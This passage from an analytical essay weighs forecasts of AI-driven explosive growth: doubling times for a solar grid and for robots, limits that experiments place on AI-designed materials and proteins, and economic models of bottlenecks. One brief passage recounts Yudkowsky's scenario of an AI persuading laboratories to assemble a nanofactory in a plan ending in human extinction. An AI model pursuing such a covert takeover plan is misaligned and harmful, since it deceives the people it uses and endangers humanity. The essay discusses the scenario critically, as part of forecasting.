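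With every material at its floor, the payback time would be 3.4 days, about a third of the 10.4 days in Binder's main estimate. Most of the improvement on today's one-year payback comes from using less material, and better chemistry could shorten the payback time by at most another factor of three.

### Factories and delays

The estimate so far leaves out the energy needed to build the factories. Normally this hardly matters, because that energy is spread over decades of production. But in an economy that doubles every few weeks, most factories are new and have produced very little, so that energy matters more.

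A cell for smelting aluminium shows how this works. Building a lightweight one takes about 2.6 million megajoules, and the aluminium it makes in a year takes 62 million. The cell must therefore run for 16 days before the energy that has gone into its aluminium equals the energy that went into the cell. Binder adds up such figures for 36 kinds of plant and gets

payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × growth rate per day

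Faster growth means younger factories, which lengthens the payback time and so limits growth. The growth rate can be at most 1 divided by the payback time, so the maximum is 0.054 per day, with a payback time of 18.7 days. At that rate, the grid doubles in 13 days.

Delays add a little more to the doubling time. A panel laid at sunset produces nothing until morning, refining copper takes a week, and most of the factories take two to three weeks to build. The table shows the shortest doubling time for the grid with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission.

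| Included | Without delays | With delays |
|---|---|---|
| Grid only | 7 days | 9 days |
| Grid and its factories | 13 days | 16 days |

The delays in the table do not include the time to transport materials between factories. Binder also considered three other designs, with shorter lines or no storage. Even if each transport step took 12 days, the shortest doubling time for all four designs would be at most about a month.

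The estimated weights of the factories are another source of error. Binder had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimate the lightest plant for each process and how long it would take to build. He then compared the ten most important with similar industries today. Per unit of output, most of Claude's plants took up to six times less energy to build than today's, two took more, and the transport fleet took 19 times less. With factories as heavy as today's, the doubling time before delays is 32 days instead of 13, so it is not very sensitive to these guesses.

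Some of the parts are unproven. Perovskite cells of this type have converted 28% of sunlight into electricity in the laboratory, but nobody makes them on a large scale. Binder's panels would have to last a year outdoors, and he gives no fallback for the perovskite. Storage would use iron-air batteries, which charge by turning iron ore into iron and discharge by letting the iron rust. Researchers have run the catalyst these batteries need for only hundreds of hours, well short of the 8,760 in a year. Binder says a simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%, so a failure there would do little harm.

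Scarce elements would quickly become a problem. The table gives the amounts of these elements needed for a grid that delivers about as much power as the world now uses (18 terawatts) and for larger grids.

| Element, million tonnes | 18 terawatts | 100 terawatts | 1,000 terawatts | Known reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | at most 0.19 |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
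| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 980 |

At 16 days per doubling, the grid would grow from 18 to 100 terawatts in 40 days. By then it would need more caesium and iodine than all known reserves contain. Seawater holds plenty of iodine, though extracting it costs more, and Binder thinks engineers could design a perovskite without caesium. But mining companies would have only weeks to open new sources. Even with unlimited materials, growth at this speed could not last long, because the panels would cover all the land on Earth in less than five months, at about 6,000 terawatts.

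### Energy is only one industry

Sixteen days is the shortest possible doubling time for energy production, but the rest of the economy could be much slower. With present methods, and without offices and other things that only people need, the maximum growth rate in Binder's own model is 1.15 per year, which means doubling in seven months. If energy then became free, the rate would rise only to about 1.5 and the doubling time would fall to five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would limit growth. To double in weeks, the economy would need redesigned versions of all its important industries, and Binder has worked out only one in detail.

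He thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much. He is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which need long supply chains and are hard to analyse from basic physics. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* says that chip production probably has the longest delays of the feedback loops that could speed up AI.

One reader of Binder's series suggested that doubling the output of advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle to fast growth. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, so the economy could make up for long delays by building more chip plants early. The reader doubted that more spending could expand such a complicated industry so fast. Binder admitted that he had not studied chips in detail and that his broad categories might hide a bottleneck. His reply works for a steadily growing economy,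 which can order its plants years ahead, but less well at the start, when the plants don't exist yet and few companies know how to build them.

### From better-directed workers to robot factories

A year before Binder's series, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made rougher estimates in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They divide an industrial explosion into three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs factories staffed by robots, and finally builds with nanotechnology.

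In the first stage, AI would watch workers through cameras and microphones, advise each of them and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain as follows:

- Workers would become about 2 times more productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Firms would become about 3 times more productive, because top firms are about that far ahead of the average.
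- About 2 times as many people would do manual work, because AI would have taken over office jobs.

The product is 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds down to 10. The paper's forum version says this could happen within a few years.

These factors probably overlap, since good firms are good partly because they have good workers. Davidson and Hadshar's threefold gain from better firms also looks high compared with the evidence Binder uses. In his source, a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and better management, research, computers and education explain about a third of that lead. Closing that part of the gap would raise an average plant's output by about 17%. Davidson and Hadshar may be comparing more exceptional firms or counting only labour, but using 17% instead would reduce the total gain to less than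 fivefold. Twice as many workers would also need more tools and materials to produce twice as much.

For the second stage, they estimate how fast robots could double if AI controlled them well but the machinery was no better than today's. In one method, they compare the output of American factories with the equipment in them. In 2022, manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The article gives these figures in billions, which must be a mistake.) If all that output became new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

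The other method is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in America earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years because new factories are expensive and take time to build. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers.

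They rightly put less weight on this second method, because it values the robot's work at today's wages, which would fall if millions of robots competed for the same jobs. Most of the article gives a doubling time of about a year, but one passage in the appendix says "a few years". The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years, while the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two.

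Binder's similar result for the American economy is only partly independent support. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, who did early work on Binder's project, with the idea for their preferred method. Binder's version is much more thorough, but both would be wrong if equipment in a fast-growing economy produced far less than it does now.

### Could robots double in days?

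Davidson and Hadshar expect the doublings to get faster as manufacturers gain experience. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled between one and five times. They assume that halving the cost of a robot doubles the rate at which robots can multiply. They then estimate that Earth has enough sunlight for 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, a billion times as many as companies had made by 2025. If the robots double once a year at first, the doubling time by the end of this expansion would be:

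| Doublings of production needed to halve costs | Final doubling time |
|---|---|
| 5 | A few days |
| 3 | A few hours |
| 1 | Less than a second |

Nobody could build a robot in less than a second, so at least the last row extends the trend far beyond the range where it holds. The assumption behind the table is also doubtful. In the two-industry economy with a six-month delay, making machines ten times easier to produce raised the growth rate less than fourfold. Copying can even slow down as costs fall. The American economy's maximum growth rate more than halved after 1947, while manufacturers were replacing workers with machines to save money.

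Organisms offer a different kind of evidence. Some bacteria double their numbers in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that anything so simple could build a modern economy, so they look at animals with brains instead. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. From these examples, they conclude that days or weeks are a reasonable limit on how fast the number of robots could eventually double.

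A rat is a stronger example than a fly because it is larger and more capable, but like the fly, it eats what other organisms have made and produces only more of its own kind. Algae grow from sunlight, air, water and minerals instead, and the fastest double every couple of hours. Binder points out that algae can't generate electricity, send energy over long distances or form large, rigid structures.

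Small machines should also copy themselves faster because their tools travel shorter distances. An engineer who commented on Binder's series had once planned a small self-copying workshop. If every machine in it is a fifth of the size, tools travel a fifth of the distance, so most operations take a fifth of the time. Each product is smaller, but so is the workshop that has to be copied. He estimated a doubling time of about five weeks, compared with about a year for a full-sized workshop that people ran during normal hours. Ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule, and some of the tiny machines would eventually have to build full-sized ones.

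Davidson and Hadshar's third stage, nanotechnology, is the extreme case of this reasoning. Binder notes that even nanoscale machines would need energy. If they stored power overnight and sent it across a continent, their batteries and cables would face the same physical limits as his grid, and doubling would still take weeks. If they used the power where they collected it, the main limit on energy production would be how thin a solar panel can be, and he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

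## How far would experiments and other slow steps hold AI back?

Binder's fastest grid needs parts that nobody makes yet, such as a plastic solar panel that survives a year outdoors. The obvious way to test such a panel is to leave it outside for a year, but an AI system with vast computing power might try to calculate the answer instead. If that usually worked, new technology could arrive almost as fast as AI could think of it, but if it rarely did, progress would depend on laboratories, test sites and clinical trials, which are much harder to speed up.

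### Calculating instead of measuring

Physicists already know the equation that describes the electrons in ordinary matter. Erwin Schrödinger published it in 1926. The physicist titotal, who examined what became of diamond nanofactories, describes his whole field as solving the equation.

Every electron repels every other, so an exact solution has to cover every possible combination of their positions. Suppose a computer uses a grid with 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all. Describing one electron then takes 1,000 numbers, describing two takes a million, and describing N takes 10³ᴺ. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons. Describing them takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

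Physicists therefore solve easier equations that give roughly the right answer. titotal's example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. He asks how long a computer would need to predict the band gap of an unfamiliar crystal to within 1%, and compares two methods. The faster one, LDA, treats the electrons as a uniform soup and often gets the gap wrong by a factor of two or more. The better one, GW, models their interactions more accurately, but its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, compared with the cube for LDA. The table gives rough times on a 128-core supercomputer, counting only each atom's outer electrons.

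| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

A billion times more computing would cut the longest of these calculations to ten minutes, but the answer could still be wrong. In the 2006 comparison titotal uses, the most careful version of GW missed the measured gap by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. He concludes that no current method can guarantee accuracy within 1% for every material. More computing would make better approximations practical, and AI might discover some, but titotal doesn't see how anyone could be sure that a good enough one exists.

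An error of a few per cent often does no harm, but some designs depend on tiny differences. When the Ottawa scientists tried their germanium tool on bare silicon, the calculated strengths of the two competing bonds differed by only 0.03 electronvolts. Chemists generally call a calculation accurate if it is within about 0.04 electronvolts of the true value, so even an accurate calculation could have been wrong about which bond was stronger.

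Simulation is still very useful for narrowing the choice. A team can run a rough calculation on 10,000 candidate materials, discard 90% of them, discard 90% of the rest using a slower but better method, and then make only the most promising of the remaining 100.

Some of the missing information can't be worked out from the laws of physics, such as which impurities a particular piece of silicon contains. titotal compares this to guessing a password that is the name of his first cat. An AI could learn a great deal about him in a week of conversation and still be unable to work out the name, because the cat came from someone his parents met once, twenty years ago.

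### The precedent of protein folding

Yudkowsky has described an AI that emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins, which then assemble into the first nanoscale factory. titotal put the chance above 99% that at least one step of the full plan, which ends in human extinction, would be impossible to compute without substantial experiments. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong, makes a similar case. An engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time only because other people have thoroughly tested every chip on it, and nobody has tested the parts of a nanomachine that way.

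Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the same reasoning would have failed badly in 2008, when people told him that even a superintelligence could not predict how a protein folds. A protein is a chain of amino acids that many weak forces pull into a particular shape, and simulating those forces is extremely slow. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicted most shapes well without simulating the folding. It had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured.

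AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. Laboratories add roughly 15,000 structures a year to the public archive, so 200 million would take them more than 10,000 years, although many of the predictions concern proteins so alike that nobody would have measured them all. Forethought's estimate that experimenters working at the current rate would have needed 80 years to match one year of AlphaFold's output looks far too low.

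AlphaFold is good evidence that an outcome can be predicted even when it is too hard to simulate. It is weaker evidence against the post on nanobots, because AlphaFold learned from half a century of laboratory results and no comparable archive exists for diamond gears. Other commenters pointed out that AlphaFold still makes mistakes, especially in long loops, and that predicting a protein's shape is easier than predicting how it will interact with other proteins. (AlphaFold 3 has since extended the method to groups of molecules.) Errors also accumulate, so a design that relies on ten independent predictions, each 90% likely to be right, has only about a 35% chance of working the first time.

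A careful designer can reduce that risk with wide margins and spare parts. One commenter quotes Drexler's observation that engineers built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses in them. Engineers still find the strength of a grade of steel by pulling a sample until it breaks, rather than by calculation, and then use the result in thousands of designs. An AI system might similarly experiment on a small set of building blocks and rely on calculation for nearly everything made from them.

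### How often do AI designs work?

Laboratory tests of AI-designed proteins have become fairly encouraging. BindCraft, a program published in 2025 by a team led from the Swiss university EPFL, designs proteins that stick to a chosen target. Between 10% and 100% of its designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. In June 2025 the company Chai Discovery announced results for antibodies, which are harder to design. Its program Chai-2 proposed up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets, and 16% of the designs stuck. The company says this was more than a hundred times the success rate of earlier programs.

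Chai-2 found at least one working antibody for half of the targets. If every design had an independent 16% chance of working, 20 designs per target would have produced at least one success for 97% of targets. The successes must therefore have clustered on the easier targets, and another 20 designs of the same kind might not help much with the hard ones. An antibody that binds to its target is also only a starting point for a medicine, which must be safe in people.

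The evidence is weaker for new materials. Forethought cites MatterGen, a Microsoft program that proposes crystals with chosen properties, as a sign that simulation can replace some experiments. Its developers asked it for a material with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, and their partners in Shenzhen made one of the materials it suggested. The sample's measured stiffness was 169 gigapascals, about 15% too low, and its tantalum and chromium atoms were jumbled instead of ordered as in the design. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later argued that the compound had been in the scientific literature since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data.

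In these cases AI greatly reduced the number of experiments, or was meant to, but people still had to make the thing and measure it.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

How much slow steps hold AI back depends on how much of a project consists of thinking. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine would add if everything else stayed the same. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei wants people to ask in the same way how much being smarter would help with a task, and how soon.

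He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He then lists what would limit them:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
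- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, however clever the forecaster.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Amodei thinks these have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical laws set limits that no one can break.

All of these limits except physical laws can loosen over time. AI could invent a test on cells that replaces a slow test on animals, or help build a bigger particle accelerator. Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first, and less as it finds ways around them.

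Biology is his main example. He estimates that major discoveries, which come about once a year and are usually tools such as gene editing or better microscopes, drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks AI could make such discoveries ten times as often, because they seem to depend on talent more than on money or waiting. The same few people often make several of them. Scientists had known about the bacterial system behind the gene-editing method CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see what they could do with it.

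Ten major discoveries a year, instead of the present one, would produce a century's worth in a decade. This fits Amodei's prediction that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. But his examples are all discoveries that people have already made, so they are poor evidence about problems that remain unsolved for lack of data, where extra intelligence might help much less.

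Medical discoveries also take time to reach patients. If testing a treatment took seven years, only discoveries from the first three years of the decade would reach patients by the end of it. Part of the delay is bureaucratic. In 2020 American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they had to give 15 days' public notice. North (2025), in a commentary on Amodei's essay, doubts that societies could fund the extra care from doctors and nurses as quickly as AI produced the advances.

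Others think Amodei is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter objects that he treats AI as if it would stay only a little smarter than the best people. The commenter argues that AI could put more thought into a single bottleneck than civilisation has put into any subject, and doesn't see how anyone can be confident that it would never find a way round. Another suggests that humanoid robots alone could speed up experiments at least tenfold. A commenter who works at Anthropic gives a 30 to 40% chance that technologies such as nanotechnology and swarms of solar collectors around the Sun would arrive within Amodei's 5 to 10 years.

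### A century in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse put numbers on a similar argument for technology as a whole in Forethought's paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion. They start with a standard formula:

rate of technological progress = constant × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

S is research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponent on S is below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Dividing by A^2.4 accounts for ideas getting harder to find, as in the AI Futures model.

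Research effort must immediately rise 21.5-fold to make progress ten times faster, since 21.5^0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40% a year, or 29-fold over the decade, to keep up that pace while ideas get harder to find. Together, these increases multiply research effort by about 620. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario, the research effort of AI systems grows fivefold a year after they match people, or ten-millionfold in a decade. By the formula, that would produce more than three centuries of progress.

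So far this treats research as pure thought. To allow for laboratories, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort into thinking (C) and physical work and equipment (P):

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 is roughly the share of research spending that goes on labour. If laboratories did not grow at all, thinking would have to increase about 10,000-fold to raise S by 620. Their cautious scenario still has a thousand times more than that. (One passage gives the cautious growth as ten billion-fold, but their own table says ten million.)

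They add several reasons why physical work may be less of an obstacle than it seems. They measure a century of progress as an average across all fields, so fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in particle physics. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiment and analysing its results. People who lost office jobs could run experiments under AI direction until robots took over the work.

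Experiments that must be run one after another are a harder problem. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different formula, in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. A ten-millionfold increase in research effort then makes progress only 13 times faster, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They admit their case no longer seems clear under this assumption.

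### Weak links

The formula for S also assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), makes the opposite assumption about the whole economy. It models production as a set of tasks that are all essential, called weak links because the slowest one limits output.

Suppose a laboratory develops materials one at a time, and each takes a year to design and a year to test. The table shows what happens as AI speeds up the design.

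| Speed of design | Time per material | Materials per year |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 2 years | 0.50 |
| 10 times faster | 1.1 years | 0.91 |
| 100 times faster | 1.01 years | 0.99 |
| Unlimited | 1 year | 1.00 |

Output only doubles, however fast design becomes. If the laboratory had as many designers as testers and all the designers became testers, output could double again, but it would still have a limit.

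In general,

output = (x^((σ−1)/σ) + y^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where x and y are the amounts that each task contributes and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. The laboratory corresponds to σ = 0.5, for which the formula becomes 1 ÷ (1/x + 1/y). Whenever σ is below 1, making x infinite leaves output equal to y. MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula for S corresponds to σ = 1, where no such cap exists.

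Their result depends heavily on this choice. With σ = 0.5 and the same weights of 0.7 and 0.3, unlimited thinking and a fixed number of laboratories would raise research effort only 3.3 times, and progress would be at most 2.5 times faster. Fitting a century of progress into a decade would then require about 190 times as much laboratory work by the end of the decade, or a doubling every 16 months. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for σ, but that estimate describes capital and labour in the economy, and thinking may replace experiments more easily than machines have replaced workers.

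Jones and Tonetti find that automation drove most past growth. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, nearly all their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Yet their model projects that growth will speed up very slowly. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher in 2060. Some versions of the model end in explosive growth, while in others a few tasks still done by humans limit growth, but the projections are similar for the first 75 years.

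These figures come from a January 2026 draft that Jones and Tonetti call very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated. In that draft, they found that machines had improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people, but they lowered this to at least 3 points in a later version.

The forecast also assumes that future automation will resemble past automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that past machines each did a narrow job, always leaving some tasks for later, whereas general-purpose AI could take over many at once. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority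 of weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the difference between the two camps to this disagreement about bottlenecks.

### Growing without the slow sectors

Even if Jones and Tonetti are right about total output, some industries could grow much faster. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century full automation* that AI could cause explosive growth without automating everything. Computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes might be enough, because together they could supply the energy and materials to make more of themselves.

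Suppose these industries double every year while nursing, teaching and the courts do not grow at all. After ten years there are about 1,000 times as many machines. But if people value the two kinds of output equally at the start and σ is 0.5, total output as economists measure it has not quite doubled. Jones and Tonetti's claim about output and Binder's claim about steel could therefore both be right. The number of machines matters more than total output for estimating how soon AI could approach the ceilings on chips and energy.

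*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* reaches a related conclusion with a model of the world economy in which larger training runs automate more tasks, up to a fixed limit.

| Most tasks that AI can ever automate | Peak growth per year | Years with growth of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 2037 onwards |
| 90% | 60% | 2038–2072 |
| 80% | 44% | 2038–2052 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 |
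| 20% | 6% | None |

In every row but the first, the remaining tasks eventually hold growth down, as Jones and Tonetti would expect, but the economy can expand many times over before they do. A permanent bottleneck is therefore compatible with decades of very fast growth, though the dates depend on the model's assumptions about AI.

Karnofsky's group of industries can escape the slow sectors only if it needs nothing essential from them. A mine that needed a court to approve each new shaft could add shafts only as fast as the court approved them. The industries must also attract enough investment. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) distinguishes machines that can physically reproduce themselves from machines whose owners earn and save enough to pay for further automation, and an economy could have the first kind without the second.

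AI research, which is supposed to drive this progress, also has slow steps. Researchers test new training methods on large numbers of chips, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a shortage of computing power for these experiments could hold progress back if better AI cannot substitute for computing power. More chip plants would relieve that shortage, just as more laboratories would relieve a shortage of tests on materials. The 16-month doubling time that laboratories would need is close to Binder's estimates for a robot economy. But more laboratories could not shorten a two-year animal study. Slow steps would therefore probably delay medicine more than electronics or materials, where many experiments take minutes or days and robots could run them side by side.

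## Are today's limits a good guide to what AI could do?

Chemists have not built a nanoscale factory, and nobody sells electricity from nuclear fusion, although researchers have worked on both for decades. How strongly this suggests that AI will not manage either soon depends on what has held researchers back, and on whether we measure their efforts in years or in hours of work.

A crude rule of probability shows why. If people have tried something for a long time without success, and we know nothing else about the problem, then

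chance of success in the next period = next period ÷ (past period + next period)

After 50 years of failure, the chance of success in the next 5 years is 5/55, or 9%. Suppose AI systems do as much research in those 5 years as people would have done in 500. If effort is the right measure, the chance is 500/550, or 91%. If the problem depends on waiting, for instance to see whether a material survives outdoors, years are the right measure and the chance stays near 9%. If the goal breaks a law of physics, the chance is zero either way.

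### Growth through two centuries of inventions

The broadest evidence for scepticism comes from economic growth. Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher who collected the sceptical arguments in 2023, point out that trend growth in income per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, even as people adopted steam engines, electricity, modern medicine, computers and the internet. The usual rate is closer to 2%, which makes people about seven times richer over a century. To get the same rise in a decade, income per person would have to grow by 22% a year.

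The philosopher Magnus Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, adds that growth has been slowing. The world economy grew about 6% a year in 1965 but only about 3% after doubling three times, whereas growth had usually sped up with earlier doublings. Slower population growth explains some of the slowdown. Vinding also doubts that machines designing better machines would be new. Intel used its own chips to design the next generation for decades, as the engineer Ramez Naam observed, and its growth still slowed as it got larger.

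Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this record is a good reason to doubt that a typical invention will speed up growth. They don't expect cheap fusion power to do it, for example. They make an exception for AI that can do nearly every job, and their reason is in a standard formula for output:

output = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital, such as machines and buildings. With ten times as much capital and the same number of workers, output only doubles, because 10^0.3 is about 2. With ten times as much of both, output rises tenfold. In every economy in the record, people could reinvest output in more and better machines, but not in making more workers. If AI systems and robots could do the work, people could reinvest output in labour too.

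The rate of growth would then depend on the cost of an AI worker. Using Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing needed to match the brain, and 2023 chip prices, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing for each worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, growth could exceed 30% a year if people reinvested a fifth of output. If each AI worker needed ten times as much computing, growth that fast would be unlikely until chips became cheaper. The estimate leaves out the cost of robots.

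New bottlenecks could also appear. Growth sped up about 30-fold, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, after the early agricultural era, and then slower population growth held it back. By the rule above, the chance of hitting another bottleneck before growth speeds up by one more order of magnitude is 1/2.5, or 40%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the real chance is considerably lower, because they looked at land, energy and capital and found none of them likely to stop growth before that point. They still give only about even odds of growth above 30% a year this century if AI automates nearly everything.

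The record is therefore a good guide while people do much of the essential work, but a poor one after that. It is also short, and someone who used the same reasoning in 1700 would have predicted almost no growth. China, which could copy what richer countries had already invented, sustained growth of around 10% a year, so the 3% record does not show how fast an economy can build things that people already know how to make.

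### Machines that are already near their maximum

Physical law is a firmer reason to expect no improvement, because it applies to every designer. Vinding gives the example of electric pumps and motors, which turn about 90% of their electricity into useful work. A perfect motor would do only about 10% more work with the same electricity. Vinding also cites the best solar cells, which convert more than 40% of the light. Hart Energy, a trade publication, makes a similar argument about ordinary silicon panels. The best on sale convert just over 26% of sunlight, and the maximum, known as the Shockley–Queisser limit, is about 33%.

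The 33% limit applies only to cells with a single light-absorbing layer, which waste part of the energy of blue light and let much of the infrared pass through. Cells with several layers can do better because each layer absorbs the colours it converts best. The best of these exceed 40%, and in 2025 the Chinese company LONGi announced almost 35% for a cell with perovskite on top of silicon. Even with infinitely many layers and concentrated sunlight, a cell could convert only about 87% of the energy it receives, so Vinding is right that solar cells will never be ten times as efficient as they are now.

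His examples are also selected. A heat pump that warms a house to 20°C when it is 10°C outside could in theory deliver 29 units of heat for each unit of electricity, but today's heat pumps deliver around 4. Mines use roughly a hundred times as much energy to crush rock as goes into breaking it. Both are mature technologies that many engineers have tried to improve.

A machine that is already efficient can still improve in other ways. Binder's plastic solar film is about as efficient as a good modern panel but takes far less energy to make. Similarly, an electric car's motor may be 90% efficient, but an 80-kilogram driver in a 1,600-kilogram car is only about a twentieth of the weight it moves. Making the car much lighter would therefore save far more energy than perfecting the motor.

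Vinding was less successful when he applied the argument to computing. In 2021 he expected silicon transistors to stop shrinking within a few years, and wrote that the rapid growth of the largest AI training runs did not seem to have continued after 2018. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the largest estimates for later runs are more than a thousand times higher. Developers achieved this increase mostly by buying many more chips, which they could have done even if transistors had stopped improving.

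### Limits outside the machine

The history of the electric motor supports a different kind of scepticism, about how quickly a working technology brings benefits. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recount that the motors worked, but owners gained little by installing them in existing factories. Large gains came nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, and only once owners had redesigned the buildings around production lines, given workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

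Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from an AI method to its effects into four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations and laws adapt. Better AI speeds up the first step most. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they conclude that AI could not remove most of the limits on its power by improving its own design, because those limits are outside the AI system.

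One such limit is that some skills can only be learnt where mistakes cause serious harm. The game program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars learn in a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving, which provides data to improve the software. But that took over two decades because developers could not let the cars crash millions of times. In another example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew.

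Habits also change slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day. That figure rose sharply in 2025, when GPT-5 began selecting the model automatically. Some limits that come from users' habits can therefore disappear quickly once a developer stops relying on users to change them.

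Laws and institutions are harder to redesign. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the cost. Ramani and Wang cite Comin and Mestieri's finding that differences in how intensively countries used new technologies explain much of the difference in their incomes during the twentieth century. Poor countries often knew about the technologies but didn't use them much. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who treat very capable AI as a solvent for human institutions.

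All this is good evidence about how quickly AI will change an average hospital or law firm, but weaker evidence about what the most willing users could do. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Narayanan, Cotra said that the most conservative adopters determine when AI has taken over every last job, but she worries about where the first explosive consequences will appear. A rule that keeps AI out of operating theatres would not slow a company that used it to design chips. People can also evade bans. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to stop skilled workers and industrial machinery from leaving the country, but smugglers took out both.

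Narayanan said it would count against his view if an AI system learnt from games or simulations and then did well at messy real tasks, or if an agent became reliable enough to do someone's shopping, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. He would also change his mind substantially if AI companies began letting their systems lead teams, handle procurement and move large sums of money. Anthropic's models now write most of the company's code, which is a step in that direction but involves much less trust. He and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. *AI is not normal technology* accepts much of what they say about slow adoption but argues that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

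### Limits of labour, cost and choice

Many things also remain undone only because few people have tried them or because they cost too much. For example, when titotal reviewed diamond nanofactories in 2023, the experimental record was mainly ten months' work by one group. By the rule at the start of this section, ten months of failure is weak evidence that a project with hundreds of microscopes would fail.

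Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s because of cost. Engineers already knew how to build a faster one, since Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But Concorde burned a great deal of fuel per passenger, and its noise kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Cheaper labour would not have solved either problem, although a better design might have.

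Limits set by cost can also be overcome when someone is willing to pay. In 2023 Ramani and Wang quoted an analyst firm's view that another tenfold increase in the computing used to train AI would need hundreds of billions of dollars more in hardware and was not practical. The cost estimate was roughly right, but the largest technology companies now invest that much every year, and by outside estimates the largest training runs have grown about 25-fold since GPT-4. Ramani and Wang also quoted a complaint that engineers had comprehensively failed to make AI drivers. Two years later Waymo was selling more than 250,000 driverless taxi rides a week.

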